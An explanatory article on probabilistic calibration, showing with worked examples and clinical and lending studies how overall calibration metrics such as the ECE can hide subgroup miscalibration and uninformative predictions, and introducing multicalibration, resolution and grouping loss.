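# How overall calibration can hide unfair or uninformative predictions for subgroups

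## What a calibrated prediction is and what it promises

Probabilistic predictions are calibrated if events happen as often as the predictions imply. For example, it rains on 70% of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists have checked their forecasts this way for decades, and the same check is now standard for statistical and machine-learning models that estimate, for instance, the chance that a patient has a disease or that a borrower will default. A model can pass this check over a whole population and still give misleading probabilities for particular groups within it.

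A probabilistic predictor is any rule that takes the available information about a case and returns a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose outcome is 1. The residual is the outcome minus the predicted probability, so a forecast of 0.7 leaves a residual of 0.3 if it rains and −0.7 if it stays dry. A single residual is weak evidence of error, because any forecast other than 0 or 1 leaves one. The average over many cases is more informative. If it rains on seven of ten days with a forecast of 0.7, the residuals add up to 7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = 0, so their average is also 0. A positive average means that the predictions were too low overall, and a negative one means that they were too high.

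Dawid (1982) stated the idea formally in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. In a very long run of rain forecasts, p is the proportion of days with rain among the days on which the forecast was close to some value ω. The forecaster is well calibrated if plotting p against ω for every ω gives the diagonal line p = ω. Current papers write the same condition as E[Y | f(X) = v] = v, which means that among all cases to which the model f gives the prediction v, the average outcome Y is v. We call this condition overall calibration because it applies to all cases pooled together and need not hold within any subgroup.

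Calibration applies to collections of cases, not to individual ones. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in their survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, that one calibrated predictor may put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and another at 30%. The two predictions don't contradict each other, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

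Real models are rarely perfectly calibrated, so in practice we ask how far off they are. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each of 1,000 clinic patients has a disease, and tests later show who has it. The table below, with invented numbers, sorts the patients into five bins by predicted probability.

| Range of predictions | Patients | Average prediction | Patients with the disease | Observed frequency | Average residual |
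|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 300 | 0.10 | 42 | 0.14 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 250 | 0.30 | 80 | 0.32 | +0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.70 | 96 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 82 | 0.82 | −0.08 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the first two points lie above it and the last two below, so the line through them is flatter than the diagonal. This means the model is overconfident, since its low predictions are too low and its high predictions are too high.

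The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. In the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used, it is the average gap between prediction and frequency, ignoring the sign, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = 0.30 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.034.

The predictions are off by 3.4 percentage points on average, ignoring the sign of the error. With the sign included, the residuals average exactly zero, because the average prediction over all 1,000 patients and the base rate are both 0.40. The ECE is still above zero because it compares predictions with outcomes in each bin and ignores the sign of each bin's gap. Within a bin, positive and negative residuals still cancel out.

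Two other measures are often reported with the ECE. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better. For the clinic, it is 0.192 if every patient's prediction equals the average of their bin. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the clinic's model reaches 0.76. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every prediction would leave it at 0.76 but ruin the calibration. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, so it is convenient for comparing models but less useful for finding out what is wrong with one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support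 medical decisions* (2024) therefore advises evaluating calibration and discrimination separately.

The measured ECE depends partly on chance and on the choice of bins. If the true frequency in the top bin were 0.90, the observed frequency in a sample of 100 patients would typically miss it by about 0.03, so some of the gap in any bin is due to chance. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for one summer of rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, and one set of forecasts gave drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

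Gopalan and Hu give an extreme example with two equally common groups of cases, one that never has the outcome and one that always does. A model that predicts 0.5 for both groups is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. If the model instead predicts very slightly less than 0.5 for the first group and very slightly more for the second, each prediction applies to only one group, and the exact ECE jumps to nearly 0.5. A binned estimate will be close to 0.5 if the number of bins is even, because a bin boundary separates the two predictions, and close to zero if the number is odd, because both predictions fall in the middle bin.

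More data does not solve this problem in general. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a theorem that no method can estimate the exact ECE accurately for every possible distribution of data, however large the sample. Guaranteeing an accurate estimate requires some assumption, for example that the true frequency does not change sharply between neighbouring predictions. They propose an estimate that needs no bins, but also call the ECE perhaps the most widely used measure of calibration. A reported ECE is best read alongside the number of bins and cases used to calculate it, and small differences between two models deserve little weight.

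### Recalibration

A model that fails the check may not need retraining. Dawid mentions the older suggestion that users should read a forecaster's "30%" as 20% if it rains on only 20% of the days given that forecast. Recalibration turns this into a procedure. The developer freezes the model, collects cases with known outcomes that were not used in training, and uses them to fit a function from old scores to new ones. Every later prediction then passes through that function.

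Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the one with the smallest squared error. It starts from the observed frequency at each score and merges neighbouring scores wherever the higher score has the lower frequency. The clinic's frequencies already rise from bin to bin, so no merging is needed. If each patient's score is again the bin average, the function maps 0.10 to 0.14, 0.30 to 0.32, and so on up to 0.90, which it maps to 0.82. Real data need more merging. In the Niamey forecasts from Europe's main weather centre, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that all values between about 17% and 38% mapped to 12.5%, and those between about 40% and 81% to 48.1%. The method assumes that higher scores mean higher risk. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes its results as suboptimal where the reliability diagram dips.

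Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. It converts the prediction p into log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), replaces z with az + b, and converts the result back into a probability. The developer chooses a and b to make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. Temperature scaling keeps only the multiplier, usually written β, and also works for models that choose among many classes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the method to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. A β below 1 pulls all probabilities towards the middle, and a β above 1 pushes them apart, but the class that the model ranks first stays first. The fitted β for the clinic's table is about 0.79, which lowers predictions of 0.90 to 0.85, raises those of 0.10 to 0.15, and reduces the ECE from 0.034 to 0.014. Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular when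 they found that the neural networks of the time were badly overconfident and that the method often corrected most of this overconfidence.

The best recalibration method depends on the model. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. For yes-or-no predictions, methods that fit a smooth logistic curve, such as Platt scaling, did best on average. For older kinds of tabular model, no method consistently improved on the original predictions. Binning methods often lowered the ECE but worsened the Brier score, because they give everyone in a bin the same prediction and so erase real differences between them. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of one dataset of telephone customers, isotonic regression was instead best for four of five models, and temperature scaling failed on models whose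 predictions bunched around two values. The larger comparison is the better guide to a default, but the audit is a reason to test more than one method on a given model.

All of these functions take only the old score as input, so two patients with the same score before recalibration have the same score after it, even if they differ in other ways.

### Why calibration matters for decisions

Most people who receive a probability have to use it to make a decision, often by applying a threshold. Gopalan and Hu use the example of an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and getting wet without one is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so carrying it is at least as good whenever p is at least 0.1. Somebody with a calibrated forecast can apply this rule to the forecast as if it were the true chance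 of rain. With a miscalibrated forecast, the rule can lead to the worse choice. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 5%. Somebody following the rule would leave the umbrella at home on those days, with an average loss of 0.18, when the loss from carrying it would have been 0.08.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, split the promise of calibration into two parts. "No surprises" means that the user's average loss will match what the predictions led them to expect, and "no regrets" means that no other rule based on the prediction alone would have done better. Both hold however harmful each kind of mistake is to the user, so the same forecasts can serve a farmer and an airport. The clinic's model fails the first part, because a doctor who treats everyone with a prediction above 0.8 expects to treat 10 of those 100 patients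 needlessly, but the true number is 18.

A calibrated prediction matches the average outcome among everyone who receives it. This guarantee takes only the prediction into account, so a user who knows more about the case, such as the patient's medical history, may well be able to predict the outcome more accurately.

People who build or oversee models want a simple way to report calibration. Guo and colleagues used the expected calibration error (ECE), taken from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, as their main measure and noted that a single number is more convenient than a diagram. Developers can use it to rank versions of a model, and a regulator or a hospital buying software can set a limit on it in a rule or contract. An outsider can also compute it from a list of predictions and their outcomes, without access to the model's workings.

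A list like that contains nothing about who the patients are, and a good ECE computed from it can hide two failures. First, if the predictions are too high for one group and too low for another, the errors can cancel out inside every bin. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) shows a nearly perfect overall diagram produced this way. Second, predictions can be right on average without distinguishing one person from another. If the clinic gave all 1,000 patients the base rate of 0.40, its ECE would fall to zero, but doctors couldn't use the predictions to decide whom to treat first.

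## How opposite errors in subgroups cancel in the overall figure

Opposite errors in two groups can cancel because the ECE puts everyone with a similar prediction into one average, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose that each person belongs to exactly one group. Among the people who receive the prediction v, let w_g be the share who come from group g, and let r_g be the average residual of those people. The average residual of everyone with the prediction v is then

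E[Y − v | f(X) = v] = Σ w_g × r_g,

where the sum runs over the groups. This only restates that the average of a whole is the weighted average of its parts. Overall calibration requires the sum to be zero at every v. Calibration within groups requires each r_g to be zero, which is a stronger condition, since a sum can be zero when none of its terms is.

At each prediction, the ECE uses the absolute value of the groups' weighted average error, |Σ w_g r_g|, where r_g is group g's error and w_g is its weight. The average size of the groups' errors, Σ w_g |r_g|, is never smaller than this, and it is larger whenever two groups err in opposite directions.

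Errors in different bins do not cancel in the ECE, as the clinic's table showed. Suppose a model predicts 0.3 for everyone in one group, where the observed rate is 0.4, and 0.6 for everyone in an equally large group, where the rate is 0.5. The average residual is zero, but the ECE is 0.10. Errors therefore cancel in the ECE only if the groups receive similar predictions. A cruder check, common in medicine, divides the average predicted risk by the observed rate. Both are 0.45 here, so the ratio is 1, and even errors at opposite ends of the scale can cancel in this check.

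### Equal groups and small groups

Suppose 1,000 people all receive a prediction of 0.5. Half come from a group in which 30% have the outcome, and half from a group in which 70% do. The first group has 150 cases and the second 350, so 500 of the 1,000 people have the outcome and the prediction is perfectly calibrated overall. Yet it is 0.2 too high for the first group and 0.2 too low for the second.

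Recalibrating on the pooled population would leave the prediction at 0.5, which already matches the overall rate. The subgroup errors still affect decisions. A doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk of at least 0.4 would treat all 1,000, including the 500 whose group has a rate of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, the doctor would treat nobody, not even the 500 whose group has a rate of 0.7. Separate predictions of 0.3 and 0.7 would avoid both mistakes and reduce the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21.

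The cancellation also depends on the share of patients in each group. If the same model is used at a clinic where 80% of patients come from the higher-risk group, and the risk within each group stays the same, the overall observed frequency becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so the prediction of 0.5 is 0.12 too low.

When one group is much smaller than the other, its error can be large and still cancel out. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 people come from a group with a rate of 0.51 and the other 50 from a group with a rate of 0.31. The expected number of outcomes is 484.5 + 15.5 = 500, so predicting 0.5 for everyone is again perfectly calibrated overall. The prediction is 0.01 too low for the larger group and 0.19 too high for the smaller one. These errors cancel because 950 × 0.01 = 50 × 0.19.

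The errors do not have to cancel exactly for the overall figure to hide them. If the majority's rate were 0.50, the overall prediction would be too high by 0.05 × 0.19, or slightly less than 0.01. In a sample of 1,000 people, chance alone typically moves the observed frequency by about 0.016, so the overall figure would give no reason to suspect a problem. A group's error can shift the overall figure by at most that error times the group's share of the population, so even a large error in a small group can go almost unnoticed. Developers who choose between models by their overall scores also have little to gain from fixing the problem, because lowering the minority's predictions to 0.31 would improve the overall Brier score by less than 0.002.

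*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives this cancellation of errors between subgroups as the reason for multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated in every group of a chosen collection.

### Risk scores that looked sound overall

Errors cancel in this way in the Framingham score, an established estimate of a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a check of the score on 1.1 million women aged 35 to 74. The overall ratio of predicted to observed cases was 1.03, but the predictions were too high for women aged 40 to 64 and too low for those aged 70 to 74. The overall reliability diagram did not show these errors. A competing score, QRISK2, had a similar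 overall ratio of 1.01 but appeared accurate in every age group, so the overall ratios were little help in choosing between the two scores.

The groups may also be defined by location. Riley and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, which researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The average ratio of predicted to observed cases was 1.02, but the 95% prediction interval for a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72. A hospital that adopted the model because of its average ratio could get predictions far too low or far too high for its own patients.

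Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, studied much finer groups and tested a correction. They used the records of an Israeli health fund to evaluate the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular risk in 1,021,041 patients and FRAX for fracture risk in 1,116,324. They formed subpopulations by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. After an adjustment to the local population, the overall ratios between predicted and observed risk were 1.01 for the cardiovascular score and 0.99 for the fracture score. But in the team's early results for the cardiovascular score, a fifth of the subpopulations had ratios above 1.49 and another fifth had ratios below 0.81. For the fracture score, the corresponding values were 1.25 and 0.87.

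The team then applied an algorithm from multicalibration research, which adjusts predictions for subpopulations instead of applying one function to all scores. In the early results, the middle three-fifths of subpopulations afterwards had ratios between 0.97 and 1.07 for the cardiovascular score and between 0.95 and 1.03 for the fracture score. The AUROC rose very slightly for both, so the correction did not make the scores worse at telling patients apart. The team fitted the correction on 70% of the data and tested it on the remaining 30%, according to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review. This rules out the simplest kind of overfitting, but both parts came from the same health fund. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) note in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* that medical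 models often perform worse when patients or records change between places or over time. The review also reports that subgroups had to include at least 5,000 people, so the study provides no evidence about smaller groups.

A simpler correction may be enough if the groups differ mainly in their base rates. Riley and colleagues describe a model of breast cancer mortality whose calibration varied widely between eight countries. When the researchers re-estimated the baseline mortality in each country and left the rest of the model unchanged, the 95% prediction interval for the calibration slope narrowed from 0.41–1.58 to 0.93–1.08. The slope is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 if the predictions are too extreme. This correction requires outcome data from every country, and it works only for groups that the developers know to separate.

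The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, published in 2023, are a real counterpart to the example of the 50 people. They estimate cardiovascular risk without using race, so two people with the same age, blood pressure and other measurements get the same prediction. If risk differs between racial groups for reasons that these measurements do not capture, the prediction will be wrong for at least one group. *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) compared ten-year predictions with outcomes among 161,202 members of a Californian health system aged 30 to 39.

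| Group | Members | Cardiovascular events | Predicted risk divided by observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 83,347 | 512 | 1.07 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 43,385 | 328 | 0.96 |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 20,137 | 143 | 0.96 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 14,333 | 203 | 0.54 |

Weighting these ratios by the number of events gives an overall ratio of about 0.94, a modest shortfall, but the predictions for Black members were only about half their observed risk. The 95% confidence interval for their ratio was 0.48 to 0.65, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ECE would be even less informative than the overall ratio. Black members' observed risk was 1.4%, so their predictions were too low by roughly 0.6 percentage points, and because they made up 8.9% of the cohort, this would add less than 0.1 points to the ECE. Measures of discrimination did not reveal the problem either, because the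 equations ranked Black members by risk about as well as they ranked the other groups.

Gauen and colleagues also tested a version of PREVENT that includes a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. The ratio for Black members rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (2026) proposes one cause of such errors. PREVENT accounts for the chance that a patient dies of something else first, but it groups all other causes of death together, and the mix of those causes differs between populations. If this is right, standard recalibration cannot correct the mismatch.

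Broad categories can hide errors too. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated PREVENT in 542,848 adults aged 30 to 79 in the same health system. The basic equation underestimated risk for White adults, with a ratio of 0.84, and overestimated it for Asian adults, with a ratio of 1.18. A fuller version with extra laboratory values and the deprivation measure had a ratio of 0.96 for Asian adults overall, which looks close to ideal, but the ratio ranged from 0.83 for Southeast Asian adults other than Vietnamese to 1.07 for Korean adults. The fuller version also worsened the underestimate for White adults, whose ratio fell to 0.63.

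Results from one health system may not carry over to another. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) studied a different cohort of more than 361,000 patients and found calibration slopes close to 1 in most ethnic subgroups for one PREVENT outcome, disease caused by clogged arteries. Whether a score is calibrated for a group depends on the population, so it has to be checked with local data.

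### Searching for groups that nobody has defined

All of these studies relied on groups that somebody had already recorded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead look for miscalibrated regions without a list of groups. They define the miscalibration field as

δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x],

the average residual among cases with the input x, which stands for all the information available about a case. The field is the difference between the true probability for such cases and the model's prediction, so it is negative where the prediction is too high.

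Most inputs occur only once in a dataset, so the method averages the residuals of similar inputs and gives closer ones more weight. If a neighbourhood mixes overestimated and underestimated cases, their residuals cancel, just as they do in the overall figure. To avoid this, a small neural network learns which inputs to treat as similar, arranging them so that the local averages are as far from zero as possible. The network could do this by isolating every case, but each average would then be a single noisy residual. A penalty for sparse neighbourhoods discourages this, and the averages for test cases use only residuals from the training data.

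Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested the method on 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters. The model's predictions were right in one cluster, too high in another and too low in the third. For example, when it predicted 0.5, the true probabilities in those clusters were about 0.50, 0.27 and 0.73, respectively. The method was not given the clusters, but its estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one on held-out cases. In a second test, the true field rose and fell in waves, and the estimates were worst where the waves were both weak and close together.

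They then studied twelve base language models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, on many subjects in MMLU and MMLU-Pro and on medicine in MedMCQA. For these, the prediction is the probability the model assigns to its top answer, and the outcome is whether that answer is correct. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred.

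For each of the 48 pairs of model and benchmark, the researchers separated the test cases with an estimated field below −0.05 from those with a field above 0.05. They compared the calibration error in the worse of these two slices with the error over all test cases, using a smoothed version of the ECE. In 18 pairs, the error in the worse slice was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that slice contained 41% of the test cases on average. Some models were instead overconfident on almost everything. In several model families, the field varied more in larger models.

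A search through enough slices will find a bad one by chance. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the training and validation outcomes for six of the pairs and repeated the whole search 20 times for each. The real gap exceeded the average shuffled gap in all six, but the margins varied widely. The real gap was 0.084 and the shuffled average 0.000 for Llama-3.2-1B on MedMCQA, compared with 0.135 and 0.063 for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF. Since shuffled data can produce a gap above 0.06, the search itself may account for part of the gap in some of the 18 pairs. This makes the exact count of hidden regions less certain, although the evidence that they exist is good.

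The estimated field can also be used to correct each prediction, raising or lowering it according to its neighbourhood. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved overall calibration on the test cases, but their effects on the slices were less consistent, and they often worsened predictions that had been well calibrated. The local correction reduced the error in both the overestimated and the underestimated slices without harming the rest. This comparison somewhat favours the local method, because the same estimated field defined the slices and supplied the correction.

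The method does not explain why a region is miscalibrated, and so far it handles only yes-or-no outcomes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that it may also miss failures in groups with little labelled data. Local averages are reliable only with enough neighbours, so the method may average a very small group together with the people around it.

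## Calibrated predictions that say little about individuals

Predictions can match the outcome rate in every group and still be of little use if they do not distinguish between people within a group. Suppose that 100 people apply for a loan. Half have a default risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.5, and their credit histories show which half they belong to. The expected number of defaults is 5 + 25 = 30. A model that ignores credit history and predicts 0.3 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that predicts 0.1 for the first half and 0.5 for the second. The ECE is zero for both, but the Brier score is 0.21 for the first and 0.17 for the second, because it also reflects how well the predictions separate people with different risks.

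### Resolution and the Brier score

In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Take all the people who receive the prediction v. Let w_v be their share of the population and o_v the share of them who have the outcome. Their mean squared error is

o_v(1 − o_v) + (v − o_v)².

The second term is the squared calibration error at v. The first would remain even if the prediction matched the outcome rate exactly. If b is the base rate, the average of the first term over all predictions is b(1 − b) − Σ w_v(o_v − b)², so

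Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σ w_v(o_v − b)² + Σ w_v(v − o_v)².

The three parts of the Brier score are uncertainty, resolution and reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and equals the Brier score of a model that predicts the base rate for everyone. Resolution measures how much the outcome rates at different predictions differ from the base rate, so it is zero if everyone gets the same prediction. Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, so it is zero for a calibrated model.

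| Predictions for the 100 applicants | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 for the low-risk half, 0.5 for the high-risk half | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| The same two numbers, swapped | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The last row shows that resolution doesn't depend on whether the predictions are in the right order. The swapped predictions separate the two halves just as well but put them in the wrong order, which increases the reliability term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, because it then beats a constant prediction of the base rate. The swapped predictions are not useful by this definition.

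*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes a more intuitive reading, which compares the model with a recalibrated version of itself and with a constant prediction. The clinic's model in the first table has a Brier score of 0.192. Perfect recalibration would reduce it to 0.190, and predicting the base rate of 0.40 for every patient would raise it to 0.240. The reliability term is the difference between the model's score and the recalibrated score, about 0.002, and the resolution is the difference between the recalibrated and constant scores, 0.050. The model's advantage over a constant prediction therefore comes from telling patients apart, and recalibration would improve its score only slightly.

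These figures are calculated as if everyone in a bin had the same prediction. With real scores, the estimates, like the ECE, depend on the choice of bins. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) also states the decomposition for isotonic regression, which needs no bins.

Missing resolution harms some decisions but not others. Suppose the lender earns 1 unit on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4 units on a default, so lending is profitable on average only if the risk of default is below 20%. With a prediction of 0.3 for everyone, the lender refuses all 100 applicants. With the informed predictions, the lender accepts the 50 low-risk applicants and expects to earn 50 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = 25 units. The "no regrets" promise still holds for the uninformative predictions, because it covers only rules based on the prediction alone, and refusing everyone is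 the best of those rules.

With a cut-off of 40%, a lender using the uninformative predictions would instead accept everyone, including the 50 people with a risk of 0.5. With a cut-off below 10% or above 50%, both models lead to the same decisions.

### Giving one group its average

Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each have this mix of risks, and the lender uses credit histories only for the first group. The predictions are calibrated within both groups. With a cut-off of 20%, the lender accepts 50 people from the first group and nobody from the second, although 50 people in the second group are just as likely to repay as those accepted. Checking calibration separately for each group, at every predicted risk, would not reveal a problem.

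*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how calibrated predictions could disadvantage qualified people without any intention to discriminate. In its example, members of a disadvantaged group S are, on average, unlikely to repay a loan. A learning algorithm that maximises the lender's returns may concentrate on people outside S, where there is more to gain, and assign the same low probability of repayment to everyone in S. If that probability equals the group's average repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated over S, but the lender rejects the qualified members of S. If S is already underrepresented among borrowers, these rejections can make the underrepresentation worse.

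If S is small, fixing this would barely improve the overall Brier score, as with the small group in the previous section. Multicalibration can rule out predicting the group average for everyone in S if the qualified members of S are among the groups it covers.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show how a bank could do the same thing deliberately. They assume that Black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, but that Black applicants tend to live in zip codes with higher default rates. The bank bases its risk scores on zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. Applicants with the same score then default equally often regardless of race, and the bank can use the scores to justify refusing nearly all Black applicants. This resembles redlining, the now illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

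Suppose that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants live in two neighbourhoods. As before, each applicant has a default risk of either 0.1 or 0.5. In the first neighbourhood, 80% of each racial group has the lower risk, so the default rate is 18%. In the second, 50% of each group has the lower risk, so the default rate is 30%. The cut-off is again 20%.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
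| Live in the first neighbourhood (score 0.18) | 800 | 200 |
| Live in the second neighbourhood (score 0.30) | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted if the bank uses only the neighbourhood | 800 | 200 |
| Accepted if the bank uses credit history | 740 | 560 |
| Low-risk applicants refused because of their neighbourhood | 100 | 400 |

The neighbourhood scores are calibrated within both groups, yet they reduce the acceptance rate for Black applicants from 56% to 20% and raise it for white applicants from 74% to 80%. Given the earlier gains and losses, the bank can also expect to earn only 100 units by lending according to neighbourhood, compared with 650 by lending according to credit history. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat this lost profit as a sign of discrimination, following the economist Gary Becker, who applied the idea even to decision makers who don't know people's true abilities. A designer who leaves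 out an important predictor through inexperience can cause the same harm as one who does so maliciously.

Anyone who controls the scores can do this without using neighbourhoods, by giving a mix of low-risk and high-risk members of a group the average risk of that mix. The scores stay calibrated but move towards the group's mean, which moves people to whichever side of the cut-off the mean is on. If the average risk of white defendants is below the cut-off for detention before trial, giving every white defendant that average score would spare all of them from detention, including those at high risk.

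Corbett-Davies and Goel tried this kind of averaging on the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence, then merged larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants. A popular measure of fairness compares groups by their false positive rate, the share of people detained among those who would not have reoffended. Before averaging, with a cut-off of 25%, this rate was much higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Averaging brought the two rates together, but only once the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

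An auditor who has scores, outcomes and group membership can compare the AUROC or the resolution between groups. A low value for one group is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the developer ignored useful information. The group's outcomes may be harder to predict from any available data, or its members may have similar risks. To find out which explanation is right, the auditor has to look at other information about the people who share a score.

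### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures how much the true risk varies among people with the same score. "True risk" here means the probability of the outcome given all the information available to the model, written Q. If S is the score and the measure of error is the Brier score, the grouping loss is

GL = E[Var(Q | S)],

the variance of Q among people with the same score, averaged over all scores. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated cancer model that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a set of patients. All the patients in one subgroup might have cancer, compared with only 20% of those in another. If the two subgroups are equally large, the average is 60%, as calibration requires, but every patient's prediction is wrong by 0.4 and the grouping loss at this score is 0.16.

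The variance of the true risk across the population equals the resolution, which is the part the scores capture, plus the grouping loss, which is the part they miss. Among the 100 loan applicants, this variance is 0.04. The informed predictions capture all of it, and the constant prediction of 0.3 captures none.

Grouping loss also covers the cancelling errors of the previous section. When a model predicts 0.5 for two equally sized groups with rates of 0.3 and 0.7, the grouping loss is 0.04, the same as for the loan applicants. The two failures are mathematically the same because both give people with different risks the same score. In practice, they differ in whether anybody has recorded the characteristic that separates those people. For a calibrated model, the grouping loss is the average square of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's miscalibration field.

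Nobody can observe Q directly, because each person has only one outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate a lower bound from the outcomes of similar people:

1. Sort the cases into bins by score and split the data into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a decision tree in each bin. The tree uses the other information about the cases to divide them into regions with outcome rates as different as possible.
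3. On the second half, calculate the outcome rate in each region and the variance of these rates around the rate for the whole bin.
4. Subtract the variance that chance would produce, and the variance that arises because a bin contains people with slightly different scores.

The correction for chance matters because in regions of 30 people with a true rate of 0.5, chance alone produces a variance of about 0.008 in the observed rates. The corrected estimate is a lower bound, since risk can still vary within a region. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of a problem, but an estimate near zero may only mean that the tree did not find the right regions.

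The team applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. As in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's multiple-choice tests, the score is the model's confidence that its top answer is correct. The team found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most models had a substantial amount on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. For one of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, isotonic regression reduced the calibration part of the Brier score from 0.017 to zero, but the estimated grouping loss went from 0.036 to 0.039. The square root of 0.039 is about 0.2, so among images with the same confidence, the chance of a correct answer typically differed from the average by around 20 percentage points.

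A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern. The estimated grouping loss was zero for topics the model had been trained on and 0.015 for new ones, both before and after recalibration. These models are several years old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the pattern suggests that developers should check for grouping loss whenever they use a model on data unlike its training data.

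### Why recalibration cannot restore a lost ranking

Recalibration left the grouping loss almost unchanged in these experiments. When recalibration applies a strictly increasing function to the scores, higher scores stay higher and equal scores stay equal. The AUROC depends only on this order, so it cannot change. People who shared a score before still share one, and their outcome rate is the same, so recalibration changes only the reliability term and leaves the resolution and the grouping loss as they were.

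Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier are functions of this kind. Isotonic regression differs slightly because it can merge neighbouring scores, which creates ties and may change the AUROC. Merging cannot increase resolution. In the lender's swapped predictions, for example, the higher score has the lower default rate, so isotonic regression would merge the two scores and predict 0.3 for everyone. A function that swapped the scores back would do better, but it would not be increasing.

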